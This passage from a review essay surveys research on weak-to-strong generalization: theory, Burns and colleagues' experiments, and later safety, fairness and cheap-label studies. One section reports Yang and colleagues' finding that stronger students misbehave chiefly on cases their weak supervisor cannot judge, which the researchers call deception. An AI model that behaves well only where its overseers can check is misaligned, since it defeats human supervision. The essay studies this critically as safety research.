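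The paper also proposes a stricter test, under which the student must outperform the same strong model without weak supervision. This is the right comparison for capabilities, since a developer already has the strong model. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo directly on weak labels for math word problems often made it substantially worse than the untouched model, though refined labels made it better. For the more capable GPT-4o-mini, the gains were limited even with refinement.

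### Refinement has a floor too

A year later, some of the same researchers found that refinement also has a limit (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*). In their more general version of the mixture model, neither direct weak training nor refinement reaches the correct answer, even with unlimited training data. With a fixed number of examples in the prompt, the strong model usually can't rule out the wrong concepts completely, so its refined labels keep some weight on them.

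They then construct a procedure that does reach the correct answer:

1. Estimate the separate concepts in the strong model's answers and in the weak supervisor's answers.
2. Match each concept in the weak labels to the nearest one in the strong model.
3. Take the weights from the weak labels and the answers from the strong model.

They describe this as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In a toy version, they sorted GPT-4o-mini's own answers into clusters, picked the cluster closest to the weak labels and trained the model on it. The model learned the intended persona without losing accuracy. Training directly on the weak labels lowered its accuracy, and refinement kept the accuracy but transferred the persona only partly.

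So current methods can be improved, and theoretical work on their limits helps researchers find the improvements. The 2024 paper proved that direct training falls short and proposed refinement, which the 2025 paper proved also falls short. The 2025 paper called for practical methods that come closer to the ideal. But even the ideal procedure takes its answers from the strong model, so it can't produce answers that the strong model couldn't have given.

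### What pretraining has to supply

Two papers from May 2026 look at how training reaches this latent knowledge. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a model in which the correct output depends on the input through a single hidden direction in a high-dimensional space. Each predictor is a guess at that direction. They represent pretraining by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which unlabelled data varies most.

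Without pretraining, the student starts from a random direction, which in high dimensions is almost certainly close to perpendicular to the correct one. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that on hard enough tasks such a student learns essentially nothing from a realistic number of examples, even if every label is correct. With good pretraining, the student starts inside a region around the correct direction. Training on weak labels then very probably keeps it there, and the bound on its error falls until it reaches a floor set by the supervisor's bias and the size of the training steps. For three example functions, the proven region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the correct direction, though in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

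The theorem bounds the student's error, so it guarantees an improvement only over supervisors whose error is larger than that bound. The student in this model can also represent its supervisor exactly, which makes the gain temporary. In simulations with good pretraining, the student's error quickly fell below the supervisor's, levelled off, and then slowly rose back towards it as training continued. A developer would have to stop training early to keep the benefit.

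Yao and colleagues also tested real language models, using 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each copy on labels from a model with about one billion parameters, on data about which answers are more helpful or harmless. Students from the earliest copies did worse than the supervisor. Students from later copies did better than the supervisor, but their performance eventually stopped improving and fluctuated. Pretraining loss predicted a copy's success less well than how easily a simple linear test could detect the relevant concept in the copy's internal activity. This is good evidence that the gain depends on pretraining, though the plateau suggests that more pretraining doesn't keep increasing the gain from the same supervisor.

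Awano and Suzuki let the student's internal features change during fine-tuning, whereas most earlier theory holds them fixed. Their student is a two-layer network that learns a reward made up of several tasks, one of which is the supervisor's speciality. The student generates its own inputs and the supervisor scores them. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student learns the feature for the supervisor's task and keeps its features for the others. On the supervisor's task, the proof guarantees accuracy no better than the supervisor's. The student therefore surpasses its supervisor in a weaker sense than in the OpenAI experiments, by combining the supervisor's speciality with knowledge the supervisor lacks.

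In the simulation, weak training brought the neurons for the target task close to the correct feature within 10,000 steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels had not finished after 20 million steps, and by then had pulled the other task's neurons towards the target feature. But the two methods also used different inputs. The weakly trained student learned from inputs it generated itself, within the small region it already associated with the task, while ordinary fine-tuning drew inputs at random from the whole space. Correct labels on the student's own inputs would presumably have saved much of the time too. A weak supervisor helps because it can easily label whatever the student generates, whenever labels are needed.

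### Repeated rounds, reinforcement learning and cheap labels

These theorems suggest that one round of weak-to-strong training can't by itself take a model past what pretraining made reachable, but they don't prove this in general. Charikar and colleagues and both Somerstep papers assume that the answer is within the strong model's reach. Yao and colleagues prove that pretraining is necessary, but only for certain hard tasks and one training procedure. They also point to theoretical work in which a larger student beats its supervisor without any pretraining, because it learns the regular pattern in the labels before it learns the scattered errors. sevdeawesome's proposed experiment, with models trained from scratch, was designed to look for this outcome. Such a student acquires a new ability, though the labels already contained it in noisy form. Yao and colleagues accept these results but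 argue that pretraining is what makes the effect reliable in large language models.

None of the theorems above covers repeated rounds, but the misfit bound implies that a second round with the same pretrained model adds nothing. If a student trains on weak labels and then labels new data, a fresh copy of the same pretrained model can match those labels perfectly because it has the same representation, so the misfit is zero. A chain of different models gains at a given step only if the next model cannot reproduce some of the last one's mistakes. Somerstep and colleagues tested such a chain by having weak models train GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o-mini. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the final model scored between 2.9 and 5.3 out of 10 for content, depending on the supervisor, against 7.1 to 7.6 with refinement.

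This argument fails if new information enters between rounds. In reasoning bootstrapping, a check such as running the code removes wrong answers, so the next round's labels contain information that neither the supervisor nor pretraining supplied. Reinforcement learning can bring in outside information in the same way. Awano and Suzuki's theorem covers training a reward model, but not the later stage in which another model is trained to score well on it. The ceiling therefore applies to weak labels alone, not to the systems developers build by combining weak labels with tests or other feedback.

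In the looser version of the misfit bound, the error due to having a limited sample shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes sixteen times as many. That could be affordable when a small model writes the labels, but more labels don't remove the mistakes that the student copies. A developer with a fixed budget might still do better with weak labels. In an invented example, the budget buys either 1,000 correct labels, which leave an error of 0.25, or a million weak ones, which bring the error close to 0.18. The weak labels are the better purchase here, even though unlimited correct labels would give a lower error than either. None of the theorems described above compares weak and correct labels at equal cost. Theorists may be getting closer to such a comparison. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites work on improved scaling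 laws, which describe how fast error falls as data or model size grows, for weak-to-strong training in a simplified type of network.

### From simplified models to language models

The conditions of these theorems are hard to check for a language model. Charikar and colleagues assume that the student can represent the correct function, and Somerstep and colleagues assume that this function is a mixture of concepts the student already has. For a task such as finding a security hole in a program, nobody knows how to check either condition in advance. If a student fails, it might have lacked the knowledge or the method might have been poor, and the theorems give no way to tell which without correct labels.

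The simplifications also leave out much of what people mean by capabilities. Nothing in a single hidden direction, or a sum of a few independent tasks, corresponds to a long chain of reasoning in which one skill depends on another. A model that becomes slightly more accurate at each step might complete a project it used to fail, and measuring error one prediction at a time would not show this. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-in for pretraining may miss what happens in very large models, and that they tested language models on helpfulness and harmlessness but not on mathematics or code.

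The theory also applies whatever the labels are about. In the misfit bound, the correct function could be a judgement about honesty or a prediction of which chess move wins. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect weak labels to bring out safety-relevant knowledge more readily than skill, unless supervisors' mistakes about honesty are harder for students to copy. Awano and Suzuki's result comes closest to showing a specific benefit for safety. They suggest that if the target task is an alignment criterion and the preserved features are the model's broader abilities, a developer could train for the criterion with little loss elsewhere. But the same theorem would apply if the developer made coding the target task.

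## Controlled experiments: how much performance weak labels recover, and whether safety follows

We can't predict from theory alone how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling a real language model will close, or whether judgements about safety will transfer as well as skill. Most experiments on either question reuse the setup of Burns and colleagues, who tested it on three very different kinds of task.

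### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues began with naive training, fine-tuning the student on the weak labels with no further changes. This worked fairly well on the 22 language datasets. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when their pretraining had used many orders of magnitude more computing power than their supervisors', and for the largest students PGR was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The rise with student size is good news for alignment, because people will need the method to keep working as models outgrow them. A developer would welcome it too, because a bigger model loses a smaller share of its potential when it trains on weak labels.

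In the chess task, the model reads the moves that led to a position and predicts the best next move. Burns and colleagues trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, trained the student on another 50,000, and tested on 5,000. PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the trend on language tasks.

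Students did worst at reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two replies a human labeller preferred. They usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was close to them in size. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train an assistant with them. A reward model trained on weak labels might do worse once another model is trained to score well on it, because that training tends to reinforce replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

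Burns and colleagues list as an open question why language tasks went so much better than reward modelling. The pattern is mildly reassuring about the risk of speeding up capabilities, because naive weak labels did best on tasks where correct labels already exist in large numbers, and worst on the one task that developers pay people to label.

### How the confidence loss works

The best-known result in the paper comes from changing what the student trains towards. A model's loss is a number that measures how far its predictions are from their targets, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. In naive training the target is the weak label. The confidence loss replaces it with a blend of the weak label and the student's own current answer, so that the student can keep an opinion that its supervisor disagrees with. In symbols, with CE standing for cross-entropy,

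loss = (1 − α) × CE(student's prediction, weak label) + α × CE(student's prediction, student's own hardened answer)

where α sets how much weight the student's own answer gets. For each batch of examples, training does the following.

1. The student gives each example a probability, such as 0.8 that a review is positive.
2. The procedure turns each probability into a flat yes or no. It sets the cut-off so that exactly half the batch comes out as yes, because the researchers had balanced the datasets to contain equal numbers of each answer.
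3. It mixes this hardened answer with the weak label in the proportions α and 1 − α, and moves the student towards the mixture.
4. It raises α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the weak label gives a review a 0.3 chance of being positive, while the student puts it at 0.8 and its hardened answer is yes, or 1. Naive training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student's prediction stays positive and rises slightly. If the student had been at 0.35 and hardened to no, the weak label would have supported that answer. The slow start presumably lets the student learn from the weak labels which task it is doing before its own answers begin to count.

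With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered nearly all of the performance gap. It also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, and in a few of the best cases it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

The method has limits that matter for capabilities. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive training. Choosing the cut-off also requires knowing roughly how often each answer should occur, which Burns and colleagues consider practical only when a task has a few possible answers. A variant without this requirement, which might suit tasks where the model writes its own answer, beat naive training on two language tasks but fell well short of the main method. The paper's biggest gain therefore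 doesn't carry over directly to writing code or holding a conversation, the things developers most want models to do.

### Smaller steps in chess and extra reading for reward models

Chess students learned well from supervisors near their own size and badly from much smaller ones, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. They put two models of intermediate size between the first supervisor and the final student, and used a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students. Accuracy kept rising as the size gap between supervisor and student widened, whereas it levelled off with naive training.

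The same procedure gave only small improvements on language tasks and none in reward modelling. That makes sense because a larger gap between supervisor and student had not lowered PGR in those settings, so there was little to gain from dividing the gap.

In reward modelling, the researchers got better results by first fine-tuning the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without using weak labels or people's preferences between replies. This also improved the student's performance when it was trained on correct labels, but PGR still rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when measured against that higher ceiling. However, some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up hints of good answers that a superhuman model would not get from its supervisors.

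### What the gains would be worth to a developer

A developer who already has the large model wants to know whether weak labels get more out of it than the alternatives would, and the results are much less impressive by that standard.

Models trained on correct labels still performed much better. With the confidence loss, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to the performance of a GPT-3.5-level model on language tasks. That is a remarkable result for the question of whether people can supervise models far more capable than themselves, but someone trying to build the best possible language classifier would get only about GPT-3.5-level performance from GPT-4.

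Burns and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the language datasets, giving the model either no examples or five correctly labelled ones. Prompting did badly at most model sizes, but for the largest models, five examples were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks, which suggests that this kind of knowledge is easy to elicit from very large models. When the five examples had weak labels instead, prompting matched or beat naive fine-tuning for the largest students, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally outperformed prompting. Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting benefits more than fine-tuning from similar questions the models probably saw in pretraining, so its advantage could shrink on unfamiliar tasks.

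On chess puzzles, some students that learned from much weaker supervisors scored above their supervisors but below a model of the same size with no fine-tuning. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, all by players rated at least 1800, which is well above a casual player's level, so a large model could already solve many of the puzzles without fine-tuning. PGR can't reveal this failure, which Somerstep and colleagues later also found with GPT-3.5-Turbo on math word problems.

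A related chess experiment trained models on correct labels for easy puzzles only, as a stand-in for people who can judge simple cases but not hard ones. The fine-tuned models beat the models without fine-tuning on the test set as a whole, but did about the same or slightly worse on puzzles rated 2000 or more. Training on easy puzzles seems to have shifted them towards playing easy puzzles well. On language tasks, where the researchers measured difficulty by the size of model needed to get an example right, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full range. The chess result counts against the idea that training a model on problems people can judge will automatically improve it on problems they can't, where both the safety hope and the capabilities worry are greatest.

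While designing their methods, the researchers also checked students against correct labels many times, which made it easier to tell which techniques worked. A developer without correct answers would lack this help. The researchers kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of this process. They tried and mostly discarded many other techniques, including smaller updates to the model, rephrased inputs and keeping only the weak labels of which the supervisor was most confident. Keeping only the confident labels helped when weak labels were around 60% accurate but stopped helping at 70% to 80%.

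The same problem arises in deciding when to stop training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to learn the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment, which requires correct labels, added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling. On language tasks it added 15 points compared with training to the end, and 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" and don't count it as a method.

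One result suggests a practical use for weak labels. In some of the language tasks, a simple classifier trained with correct labels on the internal activity of a model that had not been fine-tuned reached 72% accuracy, against 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. When the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. So the weak labels had made the model's internal features more useful for the task, even though they were often wrong. A firm with some correct labels and many weak ones could combine them this way, although Burns and colleagues ran the test to learn how the model represents the task, not to save on labelling.

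### What happens when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to copy

The average accuracy of the weak labels mattered less than the pattern of their mistakes. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. They flipped the labels of random examples, the longest or shortest examples, or the examples that a well-trained large model found hardest. The students trained on these sets varied enormously. With random errors, they often kept improving throughout training. When the errors fell on the longest examples, students quickly learned that pattern of errors.

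They then made copying as easy as possible by stating the supervisor's answer in every question and asking the student what it thought. PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 for naive training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 for the confidence loss, though results varied a lot between tasks.

This experiment simulates a possible future problem in which models easily copy human errors. Large students in the main experiments copied their supervisors' errors less than small students did, apparently because one language model's mistakes are hard for another to predict. If human errors are easier to copy, the gain from human labels could nearly vanish, for both capabilities and safety. The gain might remain when small models write the labels, since their errors may still be hard to copy. In that case, today's commercial uses would keep benefiting, but the original safety use would not.

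### A student that had never seen the categories

The language students may only have recognised tasks they had met in pretraining, so Burns and colleagues ran a test with images. The student was a model trained by DINO, a method that learns from pictures without labels or captions, so it had never seen images sorted into categories. The supervisor, a 2012 image classifier called AlexNet, labelled 40,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted by subject. The researchers then used those labels to fit a simple classifier to the student's internal features.

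AlexNet got 56.6% of the test images right. A ResNet-50 student reached 60.7%, against a ceiling of 63.7% with correct labels, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 58%. A more capable student, ViT-B/8, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 42%. Its PGR was lower despite its higher accuracy because its ceiling was so much higher.

So weak labels can draw out knowledge that a model has never expressed, not just cue a familiar task. The student still needed internal features that already separated the categories, so this counts as elicitation rather than new ability. With weak labels, the better student also scored more than ten points lower than with correct labels on the same 40,000 images.

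### Later tests on open models

The GPT-4 family is private, so other groups have had to repeat these experiments with models anyone can download. Their figures are usually lower. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports average PGR for several pairs in which GPT-2 supervises a newer language model. Naive training recovered 30% of the gap for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student and 11% for a half-billion-parameter one. For Llama students, it recovered 17% with 8 billion parameters and 3% with one billion. Larger students recovered more in both model families, as Burns and colleagues found on language tasks.

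The confidence loss did not reproduce its earlier gain. It scored slightly below naive training for all four language students, for example 15.1% against 16.7% for the larger Llama model. It did at least as well as naive training for all four pairs of image models, and raised PGR from 14% to 22% for one pair. The language results don't necessarily contradict Burns and colleagues, who found that the method helps only when the student is far larger than its supervisor. But they do mean that a developer can't expect to raise PGR from 25% to 80% just by adding the confidence loss.

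The paper's own method, RAVEN, uses three weak supervisors instead of one and scored highest for every pair, though often by a small margin. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, it recovered 29.8% of the performance gap, compared with 29.5% for naive training. With the smaller Llama student, it recovered 15.9%, compared with 3.3% for naive training, but a plain ensemble of three supervisors reached 15.4%. Two other methods for combining supervisors did far worse, with PGRs below −100% in several cases, which means that the student scored further below its supervisor than the ceiling was above it. Methods have improved since 2023, but the gains depend heavily on which models and tasks researchers choose.

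### Safety as a task to label

The 2023 paper's language datasets include some on ethics, so its data could show how well weak labels bring out ethical judgement compared with reading comprehension. But Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their charts with randomly ordered numbers, for confidentiality, so readers can't make this comparison and later researchers had to run their own tests.

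Ye, Xiao and Hui (2024), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, used very small models, with GPT-2-small supervising GPT-2-medium on two of the three tasks. Their safety task was to recognise dangerous requests, using 6,421 unsafe prompts from existing collections and 5,047 safe ones produced with ChatGPT's help. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, a PGR of 0.18. They then trained several supervisors on different samples of the data and had them vote, which raised the student's score to 0.754. They describe this as a significant improvement, but PGR fell to 0.17 because the supervisors had improved slightly more than the student.

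For toxicity, the models continued a piece of text and an automatic tool scored how offensive the result was. The average score was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. Lower is better, so the student closed 0.037 of the 0.059 gap, a PGR of about 0.63. The paper's table lists 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained open, so it understates the better of the two safety results.

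In the legal task, the model had to judge whether a passage from a privacy policy was relevant to a question. The student beat its supervisor there as well, but the task tests reading, although the paper describes all three as alignment tasks. The unsafe-prompt task has some of the same ambiguity. A model that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones has learned to classify text, which might have been easier because the two kinds came from different sources.

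Yao and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they used the same models on two datasets, one about which reply is more helpful and one about which is less harmful. The students' performance rose and plateaued over the course of pretraining in very similar ways on both. Harmlessness transferred about as well as helpfulness, and helpfulness is close to what developers mean by a better product.

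When a safety question has a right answer, weak labels seem to elicit safety judgements much as they elicit other judgements. That supports the safety case for the research, since safety classifiers are among the things Burns and colleagues hoped to build, but it doesn't support the claim that safety benefits more than capability does. To settle that, a study would need to train the same models on safety tasks and skill tasks with equally accurate labels and equally large performance gaps, then compare the performance gap recovered (PGR). None of these studies was designed that way.

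### Fairness, robustness and privacy

In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student that learns a task from a weaker supervisor also picks up the supervisor's desirable properties beyond the task itself. They examined four such properties in Pythia models, using a supervisor with 14 million parameters and a student with 410 million.

- Fairness. The models predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. A model was fairer if it gave that answer at similar rates for men and women.
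- Robustness to a change of style. The models judged the sentiment of sentences that had been reworded, for example into Shakespearean English.
- Robustness to attack. The models classified text that someone had altered slightly to make them fail.
- Privacy. The researchers gave the models the start of an email from their training data and measured how much of the rest they reproduced.

Pawelczyk and colleagues trained the supervisor and student for the task in three ways, adding training for the property to neither model, to the supervisor only, or to both. The table shows where the student outperformed its supervisor on the property and the ceiling model outperformed the student.

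| Which models trained for the property | Fairness | Change of style | Attack | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row is closest to the situation alignment researchers have in mind, in which people try to pass on a good quality through their labels. In that row, robustness to style improved from 72% accuracy for the supervisor to 75% for the student. The student was fairer than a student with an ordinary supervisor, but no fairer than its own supervisor. Training the supervisor to resist attacks raised its accuracy under attack from 71% to 78%. The student also improved, but it no longer outperformed the supervisor.

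The apparent success in the bottom row came from training the student directly for the property. A developer who can train the student directly for fairness doesn't need weak labels to transfer it. Accuracy on the task dropped by at most 1.5% for fairness and attack resistance, while the properties improved by up to 3 percentage points, which for fairness meant cutting the disparity by 60%. By the standard Hendrycks and Mazeika propose, this improves safety without improving capabilities.

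Privacy never transferred from the supervisor to the student. In ordinary training the supervisor reproduced 18% of the private text and the student 45%. Making only the supervisor more private lowered its figure to 14% and left the student at 44%. Training the student for privacy too lowered its figure to 26%, still far above the supervisor's. Pawelczyk and colleagues attribute this to size, since larger models memorise more. Even the ceiling model was no more private than the weak supervisor, so weak labels as such are not the cause. Here, though, the extra capacity that makes the student worth training also makes it less safe, and making the supervisor more private does almost nothing to prevent that.

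These models are tiny, and the pattern did not hold consistently even among them. With a 70-million-parameter supervisor, students of every size tested no longer resisted attacks better than the supervisor did, even when the researchers trained both models to resist them.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) notes, as a limitation of its approach, that a strong model could inherit a weak model's misalignment as well as its good qualities. The paper doesn't test this because its researchers had no dataset that people had labelled for malicious intent.

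### Where the errors fall when goals conflict

Average scores can hide the errors that matter most. If a student misbehaves only on what its supervisor doesn't understand, the supervisor won't notice. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern, which they call weak-to-strong deception.

Their main goal was to make models prefer harmless replies. They split a harmlessness dataset into three sets of 4,000 examples, one for training models on correct labels, one for the weak supervisor to label, and one for testing. The supervisors came from the GPT-2 family, and the students were larger GPT-2 models and OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained each student once for harmlessness alone and again with a competing goal. In one version, training pushed the student further towards the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way.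 In a more realistic version, the student also trained on 4,000 correctly labelled examples about helpfulness, which sometimes conflicts with harmlessness.

Yang and colleagues trained each model on correct labels and counted a test example as "known" if the model then gave the right answer at least 75% probability. To compute the deception score, they took the examples that a student got right when trained for harmlessness alone but wrong once the competing goal was added. The score is the share of these examples that the strong model knew and the weak one did not. If there were 100 such examples and only the strong model knew 40 of them, the score would be 0.4.

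In reward modelling, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. Scores rose with the student's capability and fell with the supervisor's. The pattern held when the researchers trained chat-style models directly on preferences, with students including Mistral-7B. By the ordinary measure, accuracy on harmlessness, the student still outperformed its supervisor in most cases.

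Calling these errors "deception" goes beyond the evidence, because the score measures where errors occur but not why, and some would land in that area by chance. Yang and colleagues partly address this by checking how fast the area itself grows as students get stronger. With the largest GPT-2 model as supervisor, the score grew faster than the area did, so the area's growth doesn't fully explain the higher score. They conclude that stronger models are probably more inclined to deceive. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the student to notice what its supervisor doesn't know, seems at least as likely. Where the supervisor is unsure, its labels are weak or wrong by construction, so they do little to keep the student harmless, and a competing goal overrides harmlessness there first.

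This reading also fits a failed remedy. Yang and colleagues gave students only the labels that the supervisor got right with high confidence, and the scores did not improve. This filtering presumably leaves the student with even less guidance on the cases its supervisor finds hard. When they removed the competing goal and compared students with ceiling models, the errors again occurred increasingly in the area that only the strong model knew. They acknowledge that wrong weak labels in that area may be the whole explanation.

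The finding is worrying even if the student did not act with intent. Weak-to-strong training is meant to help safety by producing good behaviour on cases that people can't judge, and the competing goal did disproportionate damage on those cases. Commercial training nearly always has a competing goal, because firms want models to be helpful. Yang and colleagues treated harmlessness as the goal to protect and did not test the reverse case, in which weak labels teach a skill and another goal competes with it. A skill might suffer in the same way, but a firm that trains mostly for skill would be less likely to create that conflict.

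Bootstrapping was the one remedy that reduced deception here. Yang and colleagues inserted an intermediate model between the weak supervisor and the final student, Mistral-7B. Deception scores fell consistently but remained well above zero, probably because the intermediate model knew some of what the original supervisor did not. Bootstrapping also helped Mistral learn more from the weak labels, making it more accurate, as it had done for chess students in the 2023 experiments.

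## Weak models as a source of cheap labels and training data

Most supervisors in those experiments chose between fixed answers, such as which of two replies is less harmful. Developers also want models that can write worked solutions and programs, and a weak model can make many more kinds of mistakes there. Since 2024, several groups have tried to improve strong models on such tasks with cheap supervision. They have weak models write the solutions or pick the training examples, or have people label only the easy problems. They mostly measure success by the strong model's performance, so their results are more directly relevant to capabilities than those of most earlier experiments.

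### Learning from a weak model's solutions and mistakes

*Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used three small supervisors, Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b, to train a much larger student, Llama2-70b ("7b" means 7 billion parameters). It tested the student on school-level word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). As in the 2023 setup, each supervisor learned from correct solutions to half of the training problems (7,000 for GSM8K and 6,000 for MATH), and the student got only the questions from the other half.

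Naively training the student on the weak solutions helped little. With Gemma-2b as supervisor, the student scored 10.0% on MATH, below the supervisor's 11.6%. The confidence loss doesn't suit open-ended answers, so Yang, Ma and Liu filtered the weak solutions instead.

1. The weak model writes a solution to each question.
2. The strong model sees four weak solutions as examples, chosen at random and possibly wrong, and solves the same questions itself.
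3. The researchers keep only the questions on which the two final answers agree.
4. They fine-tune the strong model on the surviving solutions, both its own and the weak model's. For GSM8K, they then repeated the process with the improved models.

Two different models rarely reach the same wrong number on an open-ended problem, so agreement suggests that an answer is correct. On GSM8K, 88% to 92% of the answers the models agreed on were correct. On MATH, the models agreed on so few questions for two of the supervisors that the researchers added some on which the models disagreed. Only 25% to 46% of the answers in the MATH training sets were correct.

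The student then learns from the weak model's mistakes. It answers each question ten times, and if the same final answer appears at least six times, the researchers treat that answer as correct. If the weak model's answer is different, they pair its solution, marked as worse, with one of the student's, marked as better. If the weak model's answer is the same, they mark its solution as better and pair it with a student solution that reached a different answer. Further training makes the better solution in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. In one example, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The weak model left out the doubling and answered 15, while the student repeatedly answered 25.

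The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. The last column uses the better of two preference-training methods.

| Supervisor | Supervisor alone | Student, naive training | Student, filtered solutions | Student, after learning from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 25.2 | 29.0 | 56.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama2-7b | 33.8 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 68.2 |
| Mistral-7b | 59.5 | 61.3 | 68.4 | 72.2 |

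The paper's PGR figures imply that a student trained on correct solutions scores about 72%, and the student that learned from Mistral-7b matched that. The weak model's errors seem to have helped. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, the student's score rose by 3.6 points, but it fell by 0.2 points when the pairs came only from the student's own answers.

As in the 2023 experiments, prompting was a strong alternative to training. With no examples, Llama2-70b solved at most 18% of the GSM8K problems. With four of Gemma-2b's solutions in the prompt, it solved 56.5%, nearly twice as many as after naive training. Four more carefully chosen solutions raised this to 64.1%, about the same as the two-stage procedure, though choosing them well is hard without correct answers. Prompting alone therefore achieved much of the two-stage procedure's apparent gain over naive training.

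The results on harder problems are modest. On the most difficult levels of MATH, the student beat the model trained on correct solutions, which Yang, Ma and Liu present as a main finding. Over the whole test, the student scored 15% to 17%, below a ceiling of about 18%, and one of the two preference-training methods made it worse. They also tried a newer strong model, Llama3-70b, and found that prompting already brought out most of its ability on both benchmarks, while further training helped little or did harm. They then moved to OlympicArena, a much harder olympiad benchmark, with Llama3-8b-instruct as supervisor. The supervisor scored 11.8%, the naively trained student 12.5% and the student trained with the full method 15.7%, which is ten more correct answers than naive training on a test of 313 questions.

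*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* applies the same idea to tasks in which a model acts over many steps. The strong model learns from a weak model's failed attempts as well as its successful ones. The researchers arrange the attempts in a tree of possible actions and search it for good training examples. They report substantial improvements in reasoning and decision-making.

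### Training a model that has no stronger teacher

Most developers can get training data from a model stronger than their own, but the developer of the strongest model can't, and this is the clearest reason it would have to want weak labels. *SwS* (2025) raises this issue for a method that finds the kinds of problem a model keeps failing and generates more of them for reinforcement learning. A stronger model normally writes the reference answers. *SwS* replaced it with a weaker teacher that might still be better in particular areas, and the student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, improved further even though it already outperformed the teacher on most tests. But the teacher was a mathematics specialist of the same size as the student, so the experiment doesn't show that a much weaker model would work.

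*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies weak supervision to reinforcement learning. The researchers run reinforcement learning on a small model, then measure how much more probable each step of the large model's own output is under the trained small model than under a reference model. They use these differences as the direction in which to train the large model. They report that the small run takes less computing power and is easier and more stable, and that the transfer keeps its performance advantage over direct reinforcement learning on the large model. If this held for the largest models, it could save developers a lot of computing power. But the large model had only 4 billion parameters, and the result depended on which stage of the small model's training the researchers used.

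Weak rewards also don't work for every model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with few examples, with noisy rewards, and with substitute rewards that don't require knowing the correct answers. Success depended largely on what the model had learned beforehand and on whether its written reasoning supported its answers. Some models quickly reached high rewards by memorising answers. Fine-tuning these models on explicit reasoning first fixed this, and more pretraining on reasoning-heavy text helped further. Weak rewards are therefore most useful to developers who already have a good model, and a developer with a poor one would do better to use their computing power on earlier stages of training.

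### Small models that choose data for large ones

A weak model can also save money by choosing which examples a strong model trains on, without writing the answers itself. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, to choose instruction-tuning data, the examples that teach a base model to follow requests. GPT-2 computes the perplexity of each response, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, with and without the instruction. The score is the first number divided by the second. If a response has a perplexity of 40 on its own and 10 with the instruction, the score is 0.25 and the example is easy. If the instruction lowers the perplexity only to 36, the score is 0.9 and the example is hard. The method keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1.

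Li and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples. Three people compared its answers to 100 test instructions with those of a model trained on all the data. By majority vote, they preferred the first model 50 times and the second 32 times, with 18 ties. On a higher-quality version of the dataset, the result was nearly even, 49 to 46. Choosing the data took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 minutes with LLaMA2-7B.

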